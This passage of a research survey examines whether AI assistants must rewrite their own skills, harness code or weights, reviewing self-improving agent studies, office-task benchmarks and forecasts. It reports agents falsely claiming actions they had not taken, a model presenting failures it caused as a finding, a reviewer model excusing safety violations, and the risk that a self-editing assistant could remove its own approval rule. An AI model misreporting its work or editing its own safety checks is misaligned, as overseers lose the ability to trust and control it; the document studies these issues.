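Each figure comes from 1,740 attempts, and the margins of error for SkillAlchemy and the human experts overlap, so the result is best read as a tie. Because it covers the full set of tasks, this tie is better evidence for automatic skill writing than MUSE-Autoskill's win on 47 tasks. An assistant given a new kind of errand could plausibly research it for about 20 minutes and write itself a skill as good as an expert's.

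But the knowledge in these skills came from documentation and other sources, most of them written by people. The system found it, checked how widely it applied and put it in a usable form, as a human assistant might before booking a first trip to Japan. None of this required changing the harness, the weights or the learning algorithm.

A skill that suits one task can also make an agent worse at the next. Wang and colleagues took skills written for exporting a 3D scene and reused them, unchanged, on two variants of the task. The first required the agent to leave some objects out, and the second required it to split the scene into named parts. Agents with no skill succeeded in four of five attempts at the first variant and three of five at the second. With MUSE-Autoskill's skill they succeeded in two and three, with the human-written skill in four and one, and with SkillAlchemy's skill in four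 and four. These results are only suggestive, because each figure comes from five attempts. They fit the worry that a skill made from one success keeps too many details specific to that success, a problem that human-written skills can apparently have too.

### Documents and tools

Human-written skills often include working programs as well as written instructions. In *Knowledge or Calculator?*, Bek, Bok and Sun (2026) separated the two, using 12 kinds of investment task, such as building a portfolio or checking whether one breaks a client's rules. They scored answers from 0 to 1.

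| What the agent had | Average score |
|---|---|
| No skills | 0.366 |
| Documents it wrote during the task | 0.371 |
| Human-written documents | 0.422 |
| Human-written documents and programs | 0.528 |
| Human-written programs | 0.561 |

The agent gained almost nothing from its own documents, although it used about twice as many tokens. It had 12 turns per task and had to spend some of them writing. Most of the advantage of human-written skills came from their programs, which did calculations that language models tend to get wrong. Adding documents to the programs seemed to lower the score slightly, partly because reading used up turns. However, the agent also accessed the programs differently in that condition.

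The fair comparison of self-written and human-written instructions is between 0.371 and 0.422, because neither condition included programs. In a smaller follow-up, self-written documents raised scores by 3.9 points out of 100, and scores were another 6.6 points higher with comparable human-written ones. This gap may overstate how much better humans write instructions, because the people who built the benchmark also wrote its skills. For one kind of task, their document listed the exact four labels that the grader accepted, so an agent without it could lose marks for phrasing a correct answer differently.

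Bek and colleagues point out that self-written skills might do better if an agent kept, tested and corrected them over many tasks, which their study did not try. A personal assistant would use skills this way, and would have months to find out which ones are wrong.

### Learning what to keep

*SkillOS* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested skills on later tasks instead of the ones they came from. One model, the *executor*, does the tasks and never changes. After each task, a second model, the *curator*, reads the record and may add, revise or delete skills in a shared collection. The executor searches this collection for relevant skills before the next task.

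The curator begins as an ordinary language model, and the researchers train it by reinforcement learning. They give the pair a series of *n* related tasks, starting with an empty collection. The main part of the curator's reward is the executor's success rate on every task after the first:

*r* = (success on task 2 + … + success on task *n*) / (*n* − 1).

The first task doesn't count because the curator hasn't written anything yet. A skill therefore earns nothing for describing a past success well unless it helps with a later task. The full reward also depends on whether the edits were valid, how useful another model rated them and how short the collection stayed.

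The researchers tested the system on household chores in a text-based simulation, such as finding an object, cleaning it and putting it away. With a small executor (8 billion weights), the success rate was 47.9% with no skills, 53.1% with an untrained curator and 61.2% with a trained one. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the executor, the trained curator raised the success rate from 66.4% to 80.2%. In a simulated online shop, where the agent had to find and buy a product meeting a list of requirements, success rose from 9.8% to 16.5% with the small executor and from 38.4% to 41.3% with Gemini.

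During these tests, the executor judged its own work, and no outside grader told the curator which attempts had succeeded. An assistant whose user seldom complains is in roughly the same position, so the gains are more relevant to office work than the chores might suggest. Ouyang and colleagues did not include human-written skills, so we can't tell whether a person would have kept a better collection.

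Early in training, the curator mostly added new skills, often padded with general tips. Later it spent more of its effort revising old skills and wrote more about what to do when a step fails. When the researchers trained it on random tasks instead of related ones, the small executor's success rate reached only 57.3%. The small executor did worse with skills from Gemini 2.5 Pro (50.7%), a stronger model that had not been trained as a curator, than with skills from the trained curator.

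The system improved by learning how to write skills during about three days of training on 16 specialised processors, under a rule that the researchers had chosen. The curator's weights then stayed fixed while it managed the collection. Learning to write skills sounds close to what supporters of self-rewriting have in mind, but an assistant built this way would have a fixed design, and its ability to write skills would have come from its developers.

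### Agents that edit their own code

Experiments with agents that rewrite their own source code are more recent. In 2025, an agent called SICA used basic file-editing tools to rewrite parts of itself and raised its score on SWE-bench, a test made of real bugs in public software. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Clune helped to create, keeps an archive of every version it has produced and chooses one to modify at each step. Its name refers to Schmidhuber's design, which required proof that a change would help, but the newer machine tests its changes instead.

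Later systems changed other parts of the process. Hyperagents, another project Clune worked on, also lets the agent edit the procedure that produces the edits. Meta-Harness gives a coding agent the full records of earlier runs. Cai and colleagues report that this led to more improvement than giving it only the scores.

In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argued that these systems wasted most of their archives. Each edit usually responded to one failure by one version on one task, while the archive contained hundreds of other attempts. Their system can compare attempts before it makes an edit. It repeats the following loop until its budget runs out.

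1. It decides whether to test an existing version or create a new one. It creates one when *N*^*α* is at least as large as the number of versions, where *N* is the number of tests so far and *α* is a setting between 0 and 1. If *α* were 0.5, then 100 tests would be enough for the system to add a new version to an archive of ten.
2. It chooses a version to work on. Versions with good results have a better chance, but those with few results also get a turn.
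3. To create a new version, it selects some evidence from the archive. This may be one failed attempt, two attempts by the same version at different tasks, or attempts by two versions from separate branches at the same task.
4. The chosen version reads the evidence, looks for a general weakness and edits its own source code.
5. The edited copy joins the archive, and the system later tests it on tasks it hasn't tried. It favours tasks that some other version has failed.

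In step 2, the system draws a random number for each version from the distribution

Beta(*κ*(1 + successes), *κ*(1 + failures))

and picks the version with the highest number. With *κ* = 1, a version with eight successes and two failures gets 0.75 on average. One with a single success and no failures gets about 0.67, but its numbers vary more, so it often wins. When the system is choosing a parent for a new version, it also counts the results of each candidate's descendants. A version with a mediocre score can then be worth editing because its offspring have done well.

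The comparisons in step 3 narrow down the cause of a failure. Suppose an assistant books a flight during the school run, and the failed attempt involved five parts of the harness, one of which is broken. An editor that picks one of the five at random has a 20% chance of finding the broken one. Now suppose the assistant has also booked a dentist's appointment at a bad time, and the two attempts have only two parts in common. If both failures have the same cause, the chance rises to 50%. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a simplified model of an agent. The proof assumes that the evidence is sound, and if two failures only look alike, the editor could change the wrong part.

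They then ran the system on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model. Changes to the harness alone raised its score from 50.8% to 93.3%, above that of GPT-5, a much larger model from 2025. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 96.9% in the harness that had evolved around Qwen.

This is a very large gain from code that an agent wrote for itself, with no change to the model's weights. However, Polyglot suits the method unusually well. Every exercise has a test that clearly passes or fails within minutes, so the system can try many edits, including bad ones. Editing a harness is also programming, so a version that gets better at the exercises may also get better at improving itself. Getting better at booking flights would not help an assistant edit its own source code.

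The agent also has no control over much of the process. In the Mendel Gödel Machine, researchers set the rules for choosing versions, evidence and tests, and those rules don't change. Hyperagents relaxes this by letting the agent edit the editing procedure itself, which makes it the closest of these systems to recursive self-improvement in code.

### A 177-line change to OpenClaw

All of those systems worked on small, simple agents with a benchmark as the target. Cai and colleagues wanted to show that the approach also works on a large assistant that people use, so they had MOSS repair OpenClaw, with DeepSeek V3.2 as its model. The faults came from a benchmark rather than a real user's complaints, and MOSS skipped its usual request for the user's approval so the test could run unattended.

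The batch contained two office audits, each in a Chinese and an English version. In one, the assistant had to list a company's most urgent support tickets and work out which had missed the deadlines promised to customers. In the other, it had to check scheduled jobs, connections between systems and warehouse quantities to find out why some stock wasn't being reordered.

At first, OpenClaw's average score was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, below the benchmark's pass mark of 0.75. It typically reported on only some of the tickets and said that its data on the others was incomplete. Occasionally it assigned a ticket to the wrong customer.

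MOSS traced the half-finished answers to how the harness handled look-up results. The model tended to put several look-ups into one shell command, so the results came back in a single block, and the harness had trouble matching each part to its ticket. It also had no code for attaching helpful notes to results that arrived this way.

After the repair, the harness adds a hint about how to use any result that covers several items. It also blocks that kind of combined command, so the model has to look things up separately. The coding agent added 177 lines and deleted one across three files, one of which only tests the new code. MOSS accepted the repair after one round.

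| Task | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Support tickets, Chinese | 0.327 | 0.533 |
| Support tickets, English | 0.253 | 0.545 |
| Missing stock, Chinese | 0.221 | 0.457 |
| Missing stock, English | 0.209 | 0.905 |
| Average | 0.253 | 0.610 |

The benchmark's own grader, not MOSS, produced these scores. The answers were also visibly better, as the assistant now classified each ticket and added a correct-looking summary of how many had missed their deadlines and by how much. The remaining errors on the ticket audits came partly from arithmetic with times, which the repair didn't address.

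Each score is an average of only three attempts, and nearly half of the total gain comes from one task. The two versions of the stock audit differ only in language, but their scores were almost equal at the start and 0.45 apart at the end. Only the English version's average score reached the pass mark.

A more serious limitation is that Cai and colleagues used the same four tasks for both the repair and the test. They did this so that one grader could score the work before and after the repair. The results show that MOSS fixed the problem it was meant to fix, but not whether the new code helps with other audits or harms other kinds of work. For example, combining commands is often a sensible way to save time, but an assistant that has to check 300 invoices might now need a separate command for each one.

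The assistant also didn't write the repair, because MOSS leaves the editing to a separate coding agent. The failures came from DeepSeek V3.2, which benefited from the fix, but the experiment gives no evidence that the model could have found the fault in its own harness or repaired it without the coding agent.

Cai and colleagues also didn't compare the patch with other remedies. An engineer who read the same failed attempts might have written a similar or better patch in an afternoon. A stronger model might have detected the jumbled results and looked the tickets up again. The simplest alternative would have been a note telling the model to look up one ticket at a time. Part of the fault was the model's tendency to combine commands, which text can influence, even though they argue that text can't fix faults in the harness. Their demonstration would be much stronger if they had first shown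 that such a note failed.

### Does it matter who wrote it?

The experiments suggest that an assistant doesn't have to write its own improvements, because those written by one agent can keep their value when another uses them. Lin and colleagues gave MUSE-Autoskill's skills to a different agent, Hermes. On the 47 tasks, Hermes scored 59.0% with no skills, 64.3% with human-written skills and 82.8% with MUSE-Autoskill's, a bigger gain than MUSE-Autoskill itself got from them. The curator in SkillOS was trained alongside a small model, but its skills also helped Gemini. The harness that evolved around Qwen also ran DeepSeek.

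These improvements are files, so a company could write them with its own agents, test them and send them to every customer. But Li and colleagues found that the benefit of the same skills depended heavily on the model and the harness, so customers with different ones wouldn't all gain equally.

Comparing an agent with its own earlier version can show that a change was useful, but not that the agent had to write it itself. Experiments that also tested human-written skills show that this wasn't necessary on these tasks, because the human-written skills did about as well as the best self-written ones and usually better. Studies of self-editing code have so far compared agents only with earlier versions of themselves or with other automatic methods. None has included engineers given the same budget and the same records of failure.

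However, the skill benchmarks give human authors one large advantage, because an expert has already written a skill for exactly this kind of task before the agent starts work. Li and colleagues counted about two million published skills, but by their scoring the average one got 6.2 points out of 12, compared with 10.1 for those in the benchmark. There may be no skill at all for the family shop's home-made stock tracker, in which case the assistant must write one or do without.

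An experiment to test whether assistants need to rewrite their own software would have to start from cases like the shop's. The researchers would give an assistant a set-up that nobody else has and let a fault appear. One copy could edit its own skills and code, another could edit only its skills, and a third would have to wait for its developers, who would see only what the user agreed to send them. The useful measurement would be how many orders the shop lost before each copy worked correctly.

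## How far today's assistants get, and why they fail

Until somebody runs that experiment, the best evidence available is the mistakes existing assistants make. Assistants whose weights and code stay fixed during use already do a good deal of office work. The case for self-rewriting therefore depends on what they still get wrong and whether they could fix it by changing their own weights or code.

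### Routine office tasks

*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 300 tasks, 161 of which resemble office work. Nearly half of these office tasks are simple jobs in a single service, such as looking something up or scheduling. The rest involve several services, and the hardest include checks on financial compliance. Every model used the same harness and started each attempt in a fresh environment, so no model could carry notes or skills from one task to the next.

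The graders relied on logs of what the agent had done and on the files it left behind, not only on its own account of its work. In a worked example, they calculate the score as

score = *s* × (0.8*c* + 0.2*r*).

Here *c* is the share of the task's requirements that the agent met, weighted by importance. *r* is the share of failed tools that the agent later got working, or 1 if none failed. The safety term *s* drops to zero if the agent does something forbidden. Each model had three tries at every task, and a score above 0.75 counted as a pass.

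| Model | Passed at least once | Passed all three times |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.3% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.3% | 62.9% |
| GLM 5.2 | 83.2% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 70.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.8% | 60.2% |
| GLM 5 Turbo | 73.9% | 57.1% |

Opus 4.8 passed 121 of the 161 tasks on every attempt, 26 on some attempts and 14 on none, which means that between 81% and 86% of its attempts succeeded. If a user gave it 20 such errands a day, about three or four would go wrong. Few employers would accept that failure rate from a human assistant, though a benchmark probably contains more awkward jobs than an ordinary day.

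The 26 tasks it sometimes passed are more promising for shallow self-improvement. In the MUSE-Autoskill experiments, an agent's own skills helped mainly with tasks it could already do occasionally, so an assistant that saved a note after each success might become reliable at these. Newer models also pass more tasks only some of the time. The gap between passing a task at least once and passing it every time grew from 10 points with Opus 4.6 to 16 with Opus 4.8.

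The pass mark is fairly generous, since an agent can pass with almost a third of the weighted requirements unmet. If no tool fails and the agent breaks no safety rule, the score is 0.8*c* + 0.2, which exceeds 0.75 once *c* is above 0.69. Ye and colleagues compare the models only with this mark and each other, so we can't tell from these scores how a human assistant would have done.

Some of the shortfall has nothing to do with learning. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 32.3% of the tasks on all three attempts when it had a small budget for reasoning before it acted, and 55.9% when it had a large one. This gain was larger than the average gain from human-written skills in SkillsBench, though the tasks were different. GPT-5.4 gained only two or three percentage points from a larger budget.

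Later models are better at operating ordinary software through the screen. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Astra can also learn unfamiliar things quickly while its weights stay fixed. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt, of the foundation that runs it, as saying that Astra used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels.

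None of these tests lasts for weeks. An attempt in Claw-Eval takes three and a half minutes on average. *ClawTrack* (2026) adds 320 tasks, including planning multi-city itineraries and reconciling online sales. These are also separate jobs, ranging from queries to one service to workflows with many steps. Such tests help show how well an assistant would do on its first day, but they don't measure whether it improves with experience, as the human standard requires.

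### Work that an employer would accept

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has compared models with its own employees (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and the design of research projects. Each model received roughly the background a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

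In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that graders judged AI outputs by the requirements Epoch applies to its employees' work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the AI. The two leaders in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these outputs if a person had submitted it. It might well have done the same with an output that barely passed in Claw-Eval.

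The models were better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgment. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style, but the chart it designed was so crammed with information that it was hard to read, while Epoch's own designer made a simple one.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) followed up in November with newer models, and again none of the six reached the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models were as good as a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the main findings.

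If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's newest Fable gained 17 points on its predecessor within a few months. An assistant that ran on Fable would have got all of that gain from a model update. Epoch dropped a basic charting task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that work.

Epoch's test is stricter than the standard for a human assistant because it compares the model's first and only attempt with what experienced employees eventually deliver, whereas a human newcomer would get comments and try again. But it is easier in that the model doesn't have to do the eleventh task any better than the first. Only part of the work, such as compiling research, resembles an assistant's.

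The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. The best agent managed 2.5% when the index first came out. The newer models also had better harnesses, so the gain isn't due to the models alone, but people made both improvements, rather than the agents improving themselves. The low scores probably overstate how far today's AI falls short as a personal assistant, because the index includes work that personal assistants are rarely asked to do, such as animating videos.

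People who use the newest models every day are more impressed than one might expect from these figures. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" a general intelligence, which it defines as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. Mollick thinks the remaining gaps are no longer about simple errors. But Mollick's definition leaves out dealing with other people, which is a large part of an assistant's job.

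For ordinary errands, extra intelligence may no longer matter much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, judged that Fable 5.2 would not be noticeably better than Opus 5.5 for most household uses, and recommended Fable 5.2 for long or difficult tasks. This is one commentator's impression, and it might only mean that both models handle errands well. It also fits the view that a model's main weakness as a personal assistant is a lack of information about the user.

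### What OpenClaw and Hermes Agent can change

Two well-known assistants, OpenClaw and the similar Hermes Agent from Nous Research, do change as people use them. OpenClaw is common enough that other researchers have built tests around it, and Ye and colleagues partly modelled their harness on it.

Cai and colleagues compare systems of this kind by what each can change. They say Hermes Agent can change its skills and memory, but not its standing instructions or its harness. SkillClaw and GenericAgent can change the same things or fewer, while EvoAgentX can also revise its prompts. Of the systems they compare, only their own, MOSS, edits the harness.

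They describe OpenClaw as "largely static" once people start using it. This is fair about its code but too harsh about the whole product, because OpenClaw keeps notes and skills between sessions. Its shell tool also lets it write throwaway programs (level 1) and change its memory and skills (level 2). It can change its own harness (level 3) only if its owner lets it edit the harness's files or adds something like MOSS. Another company supplies the underlying language model, whose weights and learning algorithm are levels 4 and 5, and neither OpenClaw nor Hermes Agent retrains it in ordinary use.

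MOSS keeps the user's sessions, notes and passwords in a separate store, so the assistant doesn't lose them when repaired harness code replaces the old code.

### An agent that learned from corrections

Pawel Jozefiak, who writes about building with AI, has run a personal agent since October 2025. At first its work was often cold in tone, or polite but wrong. *I Built a Self-Improving AI Agent. Here Is What Made It Learn* (Jozefiak, 2026) describes ending every request with a paragraph about tone, where to put the output and what to skip. The results were usually good, but Jozefiak had to write that paragraph again in every session.

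Most of it is now stored in files. When Jozefiak makes a remark like "use plain text here" or "I would not link that", the system decides whether it matters for the future and, if so, stores it in a suitable place and makes sure the next session loads it. The user doesn't have to stop and write documentation. After about six months, Jozefiak considered this loop the most important layer of the agent and thought it made the agent feel like a coworker.

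This is the kind of improvement Patel didn't see in his experiments with language models, and it happened at level 2. But the account doesn't establish how much notes can improve an assistant. Jozefiak gives an experienced user's impression rather than a count of errors before and after, and also sells kits for building such agents, including one for the corrections loop.

One of the corrections Jozefiak quotes, "Stop confirming every step", shows why it is hard to tell where a remark should apply. The user probably means that the agent needn't ask before saving a draft. An agent that stored the remark as a general rule might also stop asking before it paid an invoice. A human assistant would usually know the difference without being told, but with written memory, somebody or something has to record where the rule applies.

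Jozefiak's experience with custom software is just as relevant to self-rewriting. Jozefiak first built the agent a task manager, with phone, computer and web versions. It worked well for two or three months, but it needed constant decisions about what to show and where to find the data, and it used a lot of tokens. Jozefiak replaced it with a small open-source task board, and later with Basecamp, a commercial project-management product that had added a command-line tool for agents. In general, Jozefiak found that mature products with a little custom code on top worked better than home-made ones.

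An assistant that writes its own harness would take on the same upkeep. It might do the maintenance itself, but every hour of that work costs money and could introduce a new fault. A company that sells one product to many customers can spread the cost across them. In one small example, Basecamp supplied a command-line tool that provided a connection Jozefiak would otherwise have had to build.

By September, Jozefiak credited new models with much of the progress. In *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex*, Jozefiak (2026) named three releases in the past year that had felt like real jumps: Opus 4.6, Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra. With Fable 5, the agent knew more, found the right thing in a large context more often, and its work seldom needed fixing. The two accounts don't quite fit together, because Jozefiak says that Opus 4.6 "started everything", although the project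 was already some months old when that model appeared in 2026. In both, though, the agent improved in two ways: its files held more about its user, and other people trained better models for it to use.

### What goes wrong inside a task

Ye and colleagues read 100 failed attempts at their office tasks by hand and agreed on eight types of failure. They then had a language model sort all 648 cases in which a model had failed the same task three times. The right-hand column below is an inference from their definitions, since they did not test remedies.

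| What went wrong | Share of cases | Changes that could help |
|---|---|---|
| The agent assumed something instead of reading the data | 21.9% | Skill (level 2) or weights (level 4) |
| It used a wrong value, such as the wrong recipient | 17.6% | Note (level 2) or harness check (level 3) |
| Its steps were right but the content was poor | 17.6% | Skill (level 2) or weights (level 4) |
| It misunderstood the instructions | 15.6% | Weights (level 4) |
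| It stopped before finishing | 14.2% | Skill (level 2) or harness check (level 3) |
| It hit an error and never got past it | 8.2% | Skill (level 2) or harness (level 3) |
| It reported something it hadn't done | 2.5% | Harness check (level 3) or weights (level 4) |
| It chose a tool that couldn't do the job | 2.5% | Skill (level 2) |

These shares reflect weak models more than strong ones. Nemotron 3 Super, the worst of the 14 models in the main test, accounts for about 105 of the 648 cases, and Opus 4.6 for only 31. The table also leaves out tasks that a model passed once or twice, which make up most of what the best model gets wrong.

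The bottom row is relevant to the Viv founders' argument about combining services. Current models choose and combine tools well enough that choosing the wrong tool explains only one failure in forty. They mostly go wrong after choosing a suitable tool, for instance by sending a message to the wrong Anna. An assistant could avoid that without a new algorithm by looking up which Anna the user means, or the harness could ask for confirmation when two contacts share a name.

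Most of the other cases are failures of reasoning or care. Written advice, such as a skill that tells the agent to open the customer's record before answering, can help with some of them. It is less likely to help with taste or judgment. Fable 5.1, for example, was given Epoch's example charts and still made a cluttered one. Changing the model's weights is more promising, but that needn't happen while the assistant is in use. Misreading instructions is a problem for every user, so developers can collect examples and train the next model on them.

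A better learning algorithm (level 5) could speed up all of these repairs, but fixing the eight types of failure doesn't require one. Nothing about these failures suggests that the assistant would have to invent such an algorithm.

Perception is a separate weakness. On the 101 Claw-Eval tasks that involved video, images, documents or visual design, the best model, GPT-5.4, passed only 25.7% of the tasks on all three attempts. It passed 54.5% of those on documents and images, which matter most to a personal assistant, and 11.5% of those on video. The models tested date from the spring, and Astra's results on OSWorld suggest that models have since become better at reading screens.

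An assistant could work around some perceptual failures with a small program that extracts the text from a scanned receipt, or a skill that tells it to enlarge the small print. But if the network can't tell a seven from a one, a note or a new harness won't fix that, and the assistant needs different weights or perhaps a different architecture. It has only one user's receipts to train on, far fewer than the millions of labelled images developers have.

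### What short tests miss

Claw-Eval starts every attempt afresh, so an agent can't fail by forgetting what the user said in an earlier session. The table therefore shows hardly any of the mistakes most characteristic of assistants, such as booking a flight during a school run the user had mentioned before.

Claw-Eval's 38 consultations come closest to testing what happens when an assistant lacks knowledge of the user. A second language model plays a client who reveals important facts only when the agent asks the right questions. In one consultation, the client is an impatient professor who wants help with a statistical warning and mentions the relevant details in stages. Models did much better if their questions were more precise and better ordered, but not if they asked more rounds of them. Ye and colleagues found that the quality of the questions explained 76% of the variation between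 models.

That figure is partly a result of the scoring method, because in the professor's case the two ratings that make up question quality also count for 35% of the completion score. But good questions plausibly do help, and they take little effort to ask. One question about regular commitments would have prevented the first clash with the school run.

Instructions can also get lost after the user has given them. When a session grows too long for the context window, the harness typically replaces the older part with a summary, and later it summarises the summary. OpenAI acknowledged at Astra's launch that this can lose details. Suppose a user says in the morning, "don't cancel anything without asking me", and each summary has a 95% chance of keeping that sentence. After ten summaries, the chance that it survives is

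0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%,

and after twenty it is 36%. The model may be perfectly willing to obey but can no longer see the instruction. It also has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

OpenAI responded by letting the model in Codex keep notes during a long session and search earlier parts of the session. The notes are ordinary memory (level 2), but adding search changed the harness (level 3). An assistant that could edit its own code might have added search, and so might any engineer who had seen the problem. In this case, the developers added it for every Codex user at once.

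A rule in the harness that held every cancellation until the user approved it would be safer than either, no matter how many times the session had been summarized.

The case for self-rewriting is strongest when failures come from faults in the harness. The misrouted messages that Cai and colleagues describe and the jumbled look-ups that MOSS repaired in OpenClaw were problems in code. Claw-Eval's harness probably produces fewer such faults, because it was built for testing and is simpler than a product that connects to a dozen messaging services.

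Ye and colleagues did simulate one common problem, unreliable outside services. Each call to a service had a set chance of failing, either with an error message or with a delay of two to four seconds. When that chance was 60%, Opus 4.6 passed 56.5% of the office tasks in all three attempts, down from about 71%. The share it passed at least once hardly changed. Other models' reliability fell by up to 24 percentage points.

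A harness that waits a moment and tries again would fix much of this, and programmers have written such code for decades, so an assistant wouldn't have to discover it. But the same test suggests how a fault that affects only one user could do harm. If the family shop's stock tracker fails occasionally, the assistant will still get most orders right, so the owner may blame bad luck for weeks before anyone looks for a bug.

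### Noticing the mistake

Before an assistant can repair itself, it has to find out that something went wrong. Jozefiak's agent finds out from its user. To catch mistakes that the user doesn't see, a self-repairing assistant would have to review its own work, as MOSS does when it scans old conversations for weak answers.

Ye and colleagues tested how well a language model does this kind of review. They gave a model the full record of each conversation, including every action the agent had taken, and the program that graded it. The reviewing model missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that fixed rules had found in more than 2,000 attempts by five models. In the missed cases, the agent had taken an irreversible step before getting confirmation, made a transaction without permission, or saved something that corrupted later data. Two people independently checked the 12 cases without knowing which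 system had flagged them, and the final verdict in every case was that a violation had occurred.

Giving the reviewer the services' logs didn't help. It missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms. Across all 14 models, it missed 37 of 96 violations, and it sometimes explained away the agent's behaviour. The reviewer was Gemini 3 Flash, a small and fairly old model, so a stronger one would presumably miss fewer. Still, the result casts doubt on the hope that an assistant will find its own worst mistakes by rereading its conversations.

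Epoch's tests of much stronger models support the same conclusion. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. According to Hong and colleagues, it then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, although its own set-up had caused them.

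An assistant that misread its own failures like this could make itself worse. It might conclude from a lost message that the sister had stopped writing, or rewrite a working part of its harness and leave the broken part unchanged. MOSS reduces this danger by doing trial runs and asking for approval, but it can't replay a failure that no one has flagged.

In Claw-Eval, 125 simple rules that people had written beforehand for 86 tasks caught the violations. Ye and colleagues kept these rules out of the agent's reach until it had finished working. A personal assistant could have similar rules in its harness, such as one that stops any payment the user hasn't approved. But an assistant that may edit its whole harness could also edit that rule, so its developers would have to keep at least that part of the code somewhere the assistant can't change it.

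## How the answer changes forecasts

Today's best language models still fail about one in six attempts at ordinary office tasks. Forecasters who think better models, notes and tools will close the gap can expect a human-level assistant fairly soon, but those who think it must rewrite its own software, or learn in a way nobody has invented yet, have to allow time for that as well.

### How a requirement enters a forecast

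If an assistant can't reach the human standard without some ingredient, the chance of a human-level assistant by a given date can't be higher than the chance of having the ingredient by then:

P(assistant) = P(ingredient) × P(assistant | ingredient).

The last term is the chance that the assistant arrives if the ingredient has arrived. If the ingredient is necessary and has a 30% chance of arriving by 2030, a forecaster can't give the assistant more than a 30% chance by then, even if they think nothing else is missing. This limit doesn't apply if the ingredient is useful but not necessary.

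Few people are certain what an assistant needs, so a forecast has to average over the possibilities. The following example uses invented numbers to estimate the chance of a human-level personal assistant by the end of 2030.

| What an assistant needs | Weight | Chance by 2030 if so |
|---|---|---|
| To rewrite its own code or learning algorithm | 10% | 20% |
| Lasting learning beyond notes and skills, but no rewriting | 40% | 50% |
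| Neither | 50% | 80% |

The middle row includes the view that developers will have to supply a new learning algorithm. The weighted result is

0.1 × 20% + 0.4 × 50% + 0.5 × 80% = 62%.

The next table uses different weights. Its last column also uses 65%, 75% and 85% for the three chances, on the assumption that AI speeds up research that much.

| Weights (rewriting, learning, neither) | Slower research | Faster research |
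|---|---|---|
| 10%, 40%, 50% | 62% | 79% |
| 70%, 20%, 10% | 32% | 69% |
| 10%, 80%, 10% | 50% | 75% |
| 5%, 20%, 75% | 71% | 82% |

What an assistant needs has much less effect on when it arrives if developers can supply it quickly. A forecaster who thinks rewriting is probably necessary and one who thinks neither ingredient is necessary are 39 points apart if research is slower, but only 13 points apart if it is faster. Moving ten points of weight from "neither" to "rewriting" lowers the forecast by 6 points with slower research and 2 points with faster research.

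The weights should also change as time passes. Suppose 2030 ends without a human-level assistant. With the original weights and slower research, the chance of this was 38%, of which 8 points came from the case where rewriting is necessary, 20 from the case where lasting learning is, and 10 from the case where neither is. The weight on rewriting would rise from 10% to 8/38, or 21%, and the weight on lasting learning from 40% to 53%. With these numbers, a lack of lasting learning would still be a more likely explanation for the delay than a lack of self-modification.

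### Patel's dates

Patel gave a separate date for learning, so we can see how his belief about it affected his forecast. In his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he gave even odds that by 2028 AI would do a small business's taxes as well as a competent manager could in a week, including chasing receipts and emailing people for invoices. He gave the same odds that by 2032 it would learn on the job as easily and quickly as a person in any white-collar work. For example, after six months, an AI video editor would understand his channel and his preferences as well as a human editor would.

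He gave three reasons for the 2028 date, and they had little to do with learning on the job. A model might have to work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded, which slows training. Recordings of people using computers were much scarcer than text. Ideas that look simple in hindsight also take a long time to get working. For example, two years passed between GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering.

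He chose a date as late as 2032 because he saw no obvious way to add continual learning to existing models. He didn't choose a later one because seven years is a long time in AI, and seven years earlier GPT-1 had only just come out. This is a guess from the pace of the field rather than an estimate of the work involved. The four years between his two dates roughly show how much the learning requirement delayed his forecast, though the second milestone is also broader.

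The same belief made him more optimistic about the longer run. Copies of a model that learned on the job could pool what they learned, so he expected a sudden jump in their value once the problem was solved. Patel (2025) argued in December that either models would soon direct their own learning at work, making it pointless for companies to train them in particular skills such as using Excel, or general AI was not imminent. This leaves out the possibility that models with plenty of trained skills and good notes could do many jobs well enough.

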